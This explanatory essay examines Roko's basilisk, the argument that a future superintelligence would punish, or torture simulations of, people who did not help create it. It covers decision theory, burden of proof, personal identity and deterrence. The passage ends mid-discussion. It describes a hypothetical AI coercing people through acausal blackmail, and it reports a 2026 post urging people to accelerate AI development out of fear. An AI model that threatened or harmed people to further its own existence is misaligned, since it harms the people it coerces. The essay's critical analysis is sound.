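# Would a superintelligent AI punish people? What the decision-theoretic arguments prove and what evidence they need

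## The claim that a future AI would punish people

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The AI would punish only people who had thought about it, so merely learning of the argument would expose a person to harm. This is why the argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

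The AI in the argument makes a threat, which here means a plan to harm someone unless they do what the threatener wants, even though carrying out the plan would leave the threatener somewhat worse off. The AI cannot tell the people it wants to influence about the threat, because they live before it exists, so the threat can work only through their own prediction of what the AI will do. Writers on the subject call this an acausal threat, or acausal blackmail. Whether such a threat is possible depends on disputed questions in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose.

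### What Roko wrote

In 2010, much of the discussion on LessWrong concerned plans for a "friendly" AI by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of his proposals, coherent extrapolated volition, was roughly that the AI would work out what humanity would want after fuller reflection and pursue that. Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised money for such work. On 22 July, Roko wrote about the strain on donors who try to give everything to the cause without neglecting the people close to them. He took the problem further the next day in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The post is no longer on LessWrong, but RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, written by critics of the forum, preserves its central passage.

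Suppose that people build the friendly AI and it adopts humanity's values. Every day before its arrival, people die whom it could have saved, more than 150,000 of them according to RationalWiki. An AI that adds up harms and benefits as a utilitarian does would therefore want to have arrived sooner. It could have done so if donors had given more, and they would have given more if they had expected to suffer for holding back. So Roko suggested that the AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all of their disposable income. Existential risks are dangers to humanity's survival or its whole future, and to precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a later act that one might then have no reason to perform.

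The AI would punish some of the donors, perhaps the less generous half, while people who had ignored the subject would enjoy the good future. Roko added that donors who give more out of fear show that the threat works on people like them, which makes the AI more likely to punish them. He thought this unjust but expected a utilitarian AI to do it anyway. If the donors had died by then, the AI could punish simulations of them. That threat also assumes that a person has reason to fear what happens to a faithful copy as if it were happening to them, and many people reject this assumption.

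Roko meant all this as a reason not to build such an AI. A commenter on the post objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates sooner than they would bring donations. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) recounts Roko's reply that he was on the side of the mob, and that he wanted to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that could not use "negative incentives" on people working to reduce existential risk. Roko claimed that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who do not give. He concluded that people should build something else, though the same claim could also be used to argue that they should give, and his argument is easy to misread that way.

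Many retellings say Roko concluded that people should help the AI. Bensinger quotes Business Insider, which drew that moral, and complains that writers who describe the basilisk as a device for extracting donations never cite anyone who used it that way. The confusion is partly understandable, because Roko's post also told donors how they might satisfy the AI cheaply. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so a donor who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research would win and pay in some branch. The post's title called this the "quantum billionaire trick". Roko objected to the AI but was also hedging against it. When a commenter asked whether he was really using the trick, he answered "sure".

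### A later version without benevolence

The AI's benevolence is an awkward part of the story, since an AI that shared human values would presumably abhor torture too. In April 2026 a LessWrong contributor restated the argument without assuming benevolence. In this version the AI can have almost any goal, but it can advance that goal only in worlds where it exists, so it gains from whatever makes its existence more likely.

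The AI then reasons much as Roko's AI did. Humans who expected punishment for not helping would help more, and their help would raise the proportion of possible worlds in which the AI comes to exist, so a policy of punishing those who do not help serves its goal. To apply the policy, it might search the records of its home planet for people who had considered the argument and defied it, or simulate typical humans thinking the same thoughts, and punish the simulations.

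This is the stronger form of the argument because it assumes less about the AI's character. The post answers two natural objections. One is that punishing people wastes resources, to which the post replies that the AI could limit the waste by punishing people in only a small random share of the worlds in which it exists. The other is that no human can predict a superintelligent mind. The post replies that a person needs to model only the short piece of reasoning on which the decision to punish depends, and that anyone who understands the argument already knows that reasoning. The post doesn't claim certainty. It argues that the question is open because LessWrong users agree that the threat fails but don't agree on why, and none of their objections is decisive. It recommends that people who have already thought about the matter in depth help speed up AI development, which is the opposite of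 what Roko wanted.

### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

Both versions require the AI to have a reason to punish people after they have made their choices. Two puzzles show why some theorists think an agent could have such a reason.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, a player receives:

| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
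|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| Defect | $15 | $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, they get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating. If the other player is an exact copy of the first, in an identical situation, the two will reason and choose identically, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each.

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, replaces the copy with a predictor. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a highly reliable predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

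| Player's choice | Predictor put the million in | Predictor left the box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The structure is the same. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty.

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. The player's act cannot change what is already in the box. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both, whatever *q* is. Against the copy, with *q* now the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 10*q* and defecting is worth 15*q* + (1 − *q*), which is always more. The causal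 decision theorist therefore defects, as does the copy, and each gets one dollar.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. The choice is evidence of what the predictor foresaw, so the probability of finding the million depends on it. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000*p*, and that of taking both is $1,000,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000. When *p* is 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The agent also cooperates with the copy, because cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates.

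Logical decision theories include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and the later functional decision theory. They all hold that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The copy runs this procedure, and the predictor has in effect run it in advance, so this agent too cooperates with its copy and takes one box.

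Evidential and logical decision theorists act alike in these two puzzles for different reasons, and small changes to Newcomb's problem make them act differently. Suppose the predictor never models the player's thinking and relies on a birthmark that happens to be common among people who take one box. An evidential decision theorist who relies on that statistic still takes one box. A logical decision theorist takes both, because nothing in the predictor's method depends on the player's decision procedure. Or suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it foresees that the player will leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, because the player already knows the million is there. The predictor foresees this, so such a player almost never sees the million. A player who follows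 updateless decision theory chooses the policy that does best overall, across everything the player might observe. Leaving the $1,000 is the policy that earns the million, and the player follows it even after seeing the money.

Roko's AI is in a position something like that of the player at the transparent boxes. By the time it could punish anyone, it knows who helped and who did not, and punishing uses resources without bringing it any more help from the past. The AI fits the role of Newcomb's player better than the human does, because the human predicts what the AI will do and decides whether to help based on that prediction. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* instead casts the human who hears of the basilisk as Newcomb's player.

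Suppose an early agent, Alice, can read the complete program of a later agent, Bob. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can see that he won't use any resources to punish a choice already made, so she has no reason to fear him. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, Alice's forecast and Bob's eventual decision are two runs of the same procedure. A policy of punishing refusal might then be worthwhile for Bob because it would make Alice comply. Roko took this step from timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky has denied that the theory leads to this conclusion. The theory was also unfinished. His paper on it is about 120 pages long but, as RationalWiki points out, puts off the formal statement of the decision rule.

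### Deletion and fame

Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within hours, treating them as a possible information hazard (true information whose spread could cause harm). He banned the topic from LessWrong for about five years, but interest in the idea grew. A commenter on the original post had compared it to "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford in which an image called a basilisk kills people who look at it. By early 2011, another user had coined the name "Roko's basilisk". In July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which portrayed LessWrong's users as badly frightened.

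It is hard to establish how many readers were really frightened. Bensinger maintains that commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points, and he faults Slate for never asking how many people believed them. RationalWiki reports that some readers suffered serious distress, and that some commenters thought reading the post had put them at greater risk. Both accounts can be true, since an idea that most readers dismiss can still badly frighten a few, but neither gives a count. The ban also kept the forum's users from explaining their views during the years when outsiders were forming theirs. Roko himself took the danger seriously. Months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind the post, and he put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500.

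By then the story had spread beyond LessWrong. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video in 2015, and Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) examined the argument as a case of implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious form. In 2025 an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* alluded to it, and The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with the group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (September 2026) still introduced it as a thought experiment popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". Bensinger had disputed much the same picture of a community gripped by the argument eleven years earlier.

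### What is in dispute

People who argue about the basilisk are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the reasoning is coherent, meaning that a consistent theory of rational choice could lead an agent to carry out a threat against people whose decisions it can no longer affect. This is a problem in decision theory, which one could solve without knowing anything about real machines. Others ask whether an AI would act on such reasoning. That depends on the AI's goals, how it makes decisions and what else it could do with the resources punishment would require, so a proof that the policy is coherent would not settle it.

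A person who expected some AI to punish people would still have to decide whether and how to change their behaviour. Roko took the threat seriously and wanted people to build a different kind of AI. The 2026 post also took it seriously, but called for those who had thought hard about it to speed up the AI's development.

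## What the argument has to prove, and who has to prove it

The 2026 post treats the threat as an open question because no objection to it has won general agreement. Critics usually answer that anyone who expects a future AI to punish people should first give some reason to expect it. This is a disagreement about the burden of proof, the duty to supply reasons for a claim before expecting others to accept it. The standard of proof, a separate matter, is how strong those reasons must be before people accept the claim or act on it.

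Courts distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has the burden and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor also has the burden but must meet a higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The higher standard reflects how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and that *p* is the probability of guilt. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting when 10(1 − *p*) is smaller than *p*, which means when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) rejects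 the common belief that juries using this threshold would make ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. For example, if every defendant were 95% likely to be guilty given the evidence, juries would convict them all. About one in twenty would be innocent, and no guilty person would escape. The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are, so it is the same for every defendant, however strong the evidence.

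A court has to reach a verdict, but people discussing an idea often don't. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, argue that the aim of a critical discussion is frequently just to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and that the belief need not pass a threshold such as reasonable doubt. A good case for the basilisk might raise a reader's estimate of the threat's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The case would have some force, though the reader would still think the threat very unlikely.

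How much a defender of the basilisk has to prove depends on which of four claims they are making. A punishing AI is conceivable if people can describe it without noticing a contradiction, as any competent science fiction writer can. It is possible if such an AI could really exist and have a reason to punish. Something can be conceivable without being possible. For centuries people could conceive of a method for dividing any angle into three equal parts with an unmarked ruler and a compass, until mathematicians proved that none exists. The AI is probable if the reasons for expecting it outweigh the reasons against. The threat is worth acting on if some available act would reduce the expected harm by enough to outweigh the act's drawbacks. People sensibly insure their houses against unlikely fires, but a likely disaster may not be worth acting on if nobody can do anything about it.

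Someone who says only that the AI is conceivable needs very little argument, but someone who tells others to change their behaviour needs much more, including a reason to think the change would help. A critic can doubt the threat just by pointing to a premise that lacks support, but has to give an argument to claim that no AI could ever rationally make such a threat.

### How much credence an argument can supply

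An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A person can check this without knowing whether any of the premises is true. What the argument does for someone's credence, or degree of belief, depends on how much credence they give the premises, and evidence changes that according to Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

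Suppose we argue that a parcel will arrive today because it is on this morning's van and everything on the van arrives today. The argument is valid. If the person waiting is certain that everything on the van arrives today but gives only a 20% chance to the parcel being on it, the argument supports a credence of 20% that the parcel will arrive today. Any further credence has to come from the chance that it arrives some other way.

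Now the depot sends a tracking message that is six times as likely if the parcel is on the van as if it isn't. The odds that it is on the van become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%, and the argument supplies 60% as well. Rechecking the argument and finding it valid would have left the odds unchanged, because the argument is just as valid if the parcel is still at the depot.

When several premises are doubtful, the doubts accumulate. Patrick Suppes first proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where uncertainty is one minus probability (*Logic and Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11. If the argument needs a fourth, equally uncertain premise, the limit rises to 4/11.

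### The seven premises

Both versions of the basilisk depend on roughly the same seven premises. Some are conceptual and depend on what an idea such as harm or identity means. Some are mathematical, so one could prove or disprove them from stated assumptions. Others are empirical and depend on how people and machines behave.

| | Premise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A superintelligence able to find or reconstruct the people concerned will exist. | Empirical |
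| 2 | Its goals gain if people create it sooner or are more likely to create it. | Empirical |
| 3 | It treats its policy as bearing on people who predicted it. | Mathematical and empirical |
| 4 | What those people believe depends on what it would in fact do. | Conceptual and empirical |
| 5 | Enough of them give in. | Empirical |
| 6 | Punishing costs less than this gains, and bluffing would not do as well. | Mathematical and empirical |
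| 7 | Harm to a simulated copy is harm to the person. | Conceptual |

If the first six premises are true and the AI pursues its goals competently, it will punish people who foresaw it and refused to help. If the premise about copies is also true, the AI could punish even those who have died by then.

The mixed premises are easy to misjudge. A proof in decision theory doesn't show that a real AI would follow the theory. Game theory can show when punishing is better for the AI than bluffing, but only after someone has specified what the AI would gain and lose from each. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Roko's basilisk*, the common objection on LessWrong, its sister site, was that the AI would have no real reason to follow through. People can accept this objection to the premise about punishing and bluffing while granting most of the other premises.

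### Finding or reconstructing people

Many people who reject the basilisk, including Yudkowsky, think somebody will probably build a superintelligence. They disagree with the basilisk's defenders about what a superintelligence would do.

The AI would also have to identify the right people. If they were still alive, it could search forum posts, messages and donation records, which takes no exotic powers. But the basilisk punishes people for failing to act on what they knew, and most people who have read about the argument have never written about it. Donation records show what someone gave, but seldom whether they had thought about a future AI when they decided to give no more.

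Dead people would be harder to punish, because the AI would first have to reconstruct their minds. A person's letters, photographs and browsing history determine only a small part of what was in their brain, and a vast number of different minds could have left the same records. Greater intelligence would let the AI infer more from the same evidence, but it couldn't recover details that left no trace. Unless someone had preserved the brain, the AI could at best build a mind that fitted the surviving records and differed from the dead person in everything they didn't cover.

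The 2026 post avoids this difficulty by having the AI simulate typical humans who think the relevant thoughts, which would be much easier than simulating particular people. But the less a simulation resembles a particular person the AI wants to influence, the less reason that person has to regard its suffering as their own.

Some people might give in anyway, out of concern for the simulated victims. If simulations can suffer, torturing them would be terrible no matter whom they resembled. The threat would then be a form of hostage-taking, and it would work only on people who cared enough about strangers.

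### Whether harm to a copy is harm to the person

PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, lists three views of personal identity. On the biological view, a person is a living organism, so a computer simulation of someone is not that person, however accurate its memories. On the psychological view, a person continues wherever enough of their memories, character and intentions continue, so a faithful simulation might be the same person. On the further-fact view, identity consists in something beyond both body and psychology, such as a soul, which even a perfect copy might lack.

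The basilisk argument is strongest on the psychological view, but that view has a problem when there are several copies. If an AI made two copies of a dead person, each would continue that person's psychology equally well. They couldn't both be that person, because they aren't the same person as each other. Some philosophers conclude that people should care about psychological continuity more than identity, in which case someone could still have reason to fear for both copies.

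Philosophers disagree about whether a person can survive as a replica. *Who Are You?* discusses a 2009 poll that asked 931 philosophers whether a traveller survives or dies in a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the traveller's body and assembles an exact replica elsewhere out of new matter. In the poll, 36.1% answered survival, 31.1% answered death, and 32.6% gave some other answer. It is easier to argue for survival here than in the case of the basilisk's copies, because the teletransporter's replica is exact, made of flesh, and appears as the original disappears. A philosopher who thinks the traveller survives could still deny that a dead person survives as a computer simulation made decades later from incomplete records.

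*From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis at Caltech, argues that a person could survive on a computer. In its opening case, doctors offer a dying crash victim either a brain transplant into a new body or a scan that would upload the victim's mind to a supercomputer, which would then control a new body. The thesis recommends the upload because it would preserve functional and psychological continuity. Even if that is right, the argument relies on a comprehensive scan of a living brain, and an AI that had only records of the person would have nothing comparable.

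An argument that people should fear for their copies doesn't have to settle what makes someone the same person. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. A defence force that never misleads anyone writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences match his own at every moment, so the duplicate is reading the same message. The defence force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes.

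Dr. Evil and his duplicate both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, and nothing in their experience distinguishes them. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. Since his plans aren't worth a 50% risk of torture, he should surrender, even if he cares nothing for the duplicate.

Elga supports the equal split with a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The result doesn't affect the duplication. A man who wakes up with Al's memories should still think heads is 10% likely, whether or not he assumes that he is Al.

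Elga next considers a different assumption, that the man is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. To find the right credence in heads on this assumption, he changes the story so that the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. Whoever wakes knows that the assumption is true. He has learned nothing new about the coin, Elga argues, so his credence in heads should again be 10%. Only one distribution fits all these figures:

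| | The man is Al | The man is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Critics dispute the step that changes the story. One objection is that the man should trust his memories, conclude that he is Al, and so conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga holds that memories are no guide when a person knows that someone else has the same ones. Other critics call the step circular, because only someone who already thought the two identities equally likely would keep the probability of heads at 10%. Weatherson (*Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, 2005) objects that principles like Elga's normally confuse uncertainty with risk. A fair coin creates a known risk of one half, but no chance process decided whether the man reading the message is Dr. Evil. Elga himself was "not entirely comfortable" with letting Dr. Evil be deterred, according to the blog post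 *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), whose author guesses that Elga would not give in.

If Elga is right, a threat against a copy could worry even people who don't identify with their copies, which is an important gain for the basilisk's defenders. The copy could also exist much later, since Elga applies the same reasoning to a man who wakes twice in one night, forgets the first waking, and so can't tell whether it is one o'clock or two. But the AI would have to make copies that relived the person's decision and couldn't tell they were copies. A copy made only for punishment would not share the experience of someone sitting at home deciding whether to donate.

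Elga's principle divides credence only between people in the same possible world, and Dr. Evil is certain that his duplicate exists. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle so that everyone must think they are as likely as not to be a brain in a vat with the same experiences. A person cannot be more confident that they are a copy than that copies exist. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such copies ever exist should put the chance of being one at no more than 1 in 1,000, however many the AI would make.

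### Multiplying the premises

If the seven premises were independent, meaning that the truth of one didn't affect the probability of the others, the probability that all seven are true would be the product of their separate probabilities.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all seven are true |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 (one in ten million) |

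Even someone who found every premise 90% likely should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the premises are not independent. The probability that all seven are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If someone gives the first premise 0.5 and each later one 0.8 given the earlier ones, the result is 0.5 × 0.8⁶, or about 0.13. That is roughly seventeen times the result for seven independent premises at 0.5 each.

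Some of the premises support each other. The more an AI gains from existing sooner, the more easily that gain outweighs what it loses by punishing people. Other premises conflict. If people give in out of fear alone, it is more likely that enough of them will, but their fear then doesn't depend on what the AI would actually do, so a bluff would work as well as a real threat.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy and thinks people should avoid it altogether. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives his main example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction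 markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's figures didn't account for this. The entry grants that a low estimate in advance might still have been reasonable.

The method also lets a sceptic make almost anything look unlikely, because people hesitate to give any single stage a probability close to one. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, gives an example in which the true probability is 0.9. Someone splits the claim into two dozen parts and gives each a generous-looking 0.95. If the parts are treated as independent, the result is about 0.29. To reach 0.9, each part would need a probability of about 0.996. A commenter on the dialogue replied that the multiplication rule is still true, and that people go wrong when they don't really imagine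 the earlier stages as having happened, or when they count a stage as necessary although there is a way around it.

The basilisk argument has unnecessary premises of this kind. An AI that arrived while the people concerned were still alive could punish them directly, without any copies, and people who would give in to protect a simulated stranger don't have to believe that the stranger is themselves. Counting an unnecessary premise can make the limit on the conclusion's uncertainty much too high. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, four premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to a limit of 9/11. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the most doubtful premise, and it needs only one of the two with an uncertainty of 2/11, so the limit falls to 3/11.

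Defenders can make the opposite mistake of inflating a probability by listing alternative routes to an outcome, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Assigning a modest-looking 5% to each of ten independent routes gives the outcome a 40% chance. If the true figure for each route is closer to 0.1%, the total is about 1%. People also tend to overrate long chains of events unless someone makes them multiply the probabilities of the stages. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help to explain this alleged error. In ordinary life, passing one stage is often a good sign for the next.

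The probability that all seven premises are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, whether or not the premises are independent. If there is only a 1% chance that people's beliefs depend on what the AI would actually do, the argument justifies at most 1% credence in its conclusion, even if the other six premises are certain. A defender who disagrees has to offer evidence for that premise or an argument that doesn't need it.

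### Shifting the burden

The 2026 post relies partly on the lack of an agreed refutation. This is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks usually list as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) defends some versions as legitimate and describes the textbook examples as weak inductive arguments. If a drug has passed many careful trials without harming anyone, that is good evidence that it is safe, because a dangerous drug would probably have hurt someone by then.

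The same test applies to the basilisk. The lack of an agreed refutation is strong evidence that the threat works only if critics would probably have agreed on one by now had it not worked. That is doubtful, since philosophers still dispute what is wrong with Zeno's argument that Achilles cannot overtake the tortoise, even though nearly everyone accepts that he can. Suppose critics would certainly fail to agree if the threat worked, and would have an 80% chance of failing to agree if it didn't. Their disagreement then multiplies the odds that the threat works by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.25 to 1,000.

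The author also argues that because the possible harm is so extreme, those who deny that the AI would punish people must show that the reasons against punishing would almost certainly prevail. This is a reply to the objection that superintelligent minds might share a norm against harming others for leverage, which the author finds comforting but inconclusive.

The principle behind this is reasonable. A builder who wants to admit visitors to a construction site has to show that it is safe, and the visitors don't have to prove that it is dangerous. Since a mistake could kill someone, it makes sense to keep them out until then. But the rule only determines who must investigate and what everyone should do in the meantime. It doesn't make an accident more likely, just as the presumption of innocence doesn't make a defendant less likely to have committed the crime. People also know from long experience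 that construction sites injure visitors, so the builder has a real hazard to address.

Higher stakes lower the probability needed to justify a precaution. Suppose a $50 smoke alarm would prevent a fire from causing $100,000 of damage. The alarm is worth buying if the probability of such a fire is above 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05%. If the possible damage were $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.005%. The homeowner should then act on weaker evidence, but the house is no more likely to catch fire. With large enough stakes, the threshold falls below almost any credence. This is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates the calculation.

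The post describes a person who gave the basilisk a probability of 0.1%, ignored it and was tortured, and suggests that this person would probably decide they had not fully grasped the risk. They would no doubt regret ignoring it. Someone struck by lightning on a walk may also wish they had stayed at home, but that doesn't show that the walk was a bad decision or that lightning was more likely than they had thought.

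The smoke alarm calculation also depends on the alarm working. Someone who accepts a very low standard for acting on the basilisk still needs a reason to think that speeding up AI development reduces the danger, and Roko thought the answer was to build a different kind of AI. Moving the burden of proof doesn't provide that reason, and a critic could use the same rule to demand proof that no future AI will punish the people who helped.

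## Making a threat and carrying it out

The common objection on LessWrong is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people once they had made their choices. This problem applies to threats in general. Making a threat and carrying it out are separate decisions, and someone can have a good reason to make a threat but no reason to carry it out.

Suppose a threatener demands something from a target. The target either gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either punishes the target or does nothing.

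| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | +5 | −3 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −1 | −10 |

We can solve this game by starting from the last decision. Once the target has refused, punishing only lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so a threatener who follows causal decision theory doesn't punish. A target who foresees this can refuse without losing anything, so the threat fails even though the punishment would have been much worse for the target than meeting the demand.

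The threatener would do better if the target expected punishment. The target would then give in, losing 3 instead of 10, and the threatener would gain 5 without punishing anyone. The target doesn't have to be certain of punishment. If *r* is the probability of punishment, refusing has an expected loss of 10*r*, so giving in is better whenever *r* is above 0.3. The threatener therefore has to give the target good reason to believe the probability is above 0.3.

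### How threateners make themselves believed

One solution is for the threatener to give up the freedom to back down. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this and has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to them, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

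The bet works because the seller can see it and the buyer can't cancel it. If the seller never learned of it, the buyer would have given up flexibility for nothing. An AI could bind itself this way when dealing with people alive at the same time, but people who chose before it existed had no commitment to see. Roko wrote that the AI might have "precommitted" to punish donors, but an AI that binds itself after the donors have chosen only gives up the option of saving its resources.

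The AI's builders could commit it in advance to carrying out the threat. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka notes that a defender whose threats nobody believes can hand the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Developers who publicly built such a machine would be making an ordinary threat, which other people could investigate. The basilisk is supposed to threaten people even if nobody has built or announced such a machine.

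Reputation can also make a threat credible. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has to protect its reputation in later cases. But in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), the economist Reinhard Selten found a problem with this kind of reasoning. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

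In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. It has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town either, because a price war there wouldn't affect what happens in the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40. Yet if it fought the first three rivals and frightened off the other 17, it would earn 85. It would still earn more than 40 if it had to fight 11 before the rest stayed out. Selten thought that game theory conflicted with how people would plausibly behave in this case, and that explaining their behaviour required a theory of limited rationality. David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered another explanation in 1982. If the rivals suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars, even a chain that doesn't enjoy them has reason to fight early on to keep the rivals in doubt.

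An AI might likewise punish people who had refused to help create it so that others it still had to deal with would think it ruthless. This would be an ordinary causal reason to punish, and anyone who foresaw it would have some reason to be afraid. But the AI would need an audience that knew about the punishment and whose behaviour it still wanted to change. It could impress that audience more directly by carrying out threats it had made to people around at the time. It would not need to deter others from refusing to help create it, since it would already exist.

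A threatener who enjoys revenge doesn't need a reputation or a binding device to carry out a threat. If punishing lowered the threatener's payoff in the two-step game by 1 but gave it satisfaction worth 2, punishing would be the best act after a refusal, even for a causal decision theorist. An AI could have such a taste, but nothing in either version of the basilisk gives it one. Wanting to exist sooner doesn't entail wanting revenge on those who didn't help. The AI could alter itself to want revenge, but by then the change would not increase the help it had received. If somebody built a vengeful AI, it would punish people whether or not they had predicted it, and its goals, rather than decision theory, would explain why.

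### Whether carrying out a failed threat can be rational

Without any of these devices, the AI needs some other reason to punish. During the Cold War, philosophers debated whether such a reason could exist, because nuclear deterrence seemed to depend on one. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes an influential position in 1950s strategic thinking, whose supporters accepted that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational.

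Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky, because leaks or spies would probably expose it. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, so it would be wrong even after an attack. Kavka argues that the nation should still form the intention, because doing so will very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody will be hurt.

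He then argues that a rational and moral agent couldn't form this intention. Such an agent knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and nobody can rationally intend to do what they know they will have conclusive reason not to do. The best such an agent could do is try to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education, and hope to end up willing to retaliate.

David Gauthier defended retaliation in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) that Gauthier was interested in cases where intending an act is best for an agent but performing it is not. Gauthier held that the intention is rational in such cases, and that this makes the act rational too. If it was rational for a nation to adopt a policy of retaliation, it would then be rational for it to retaliate.

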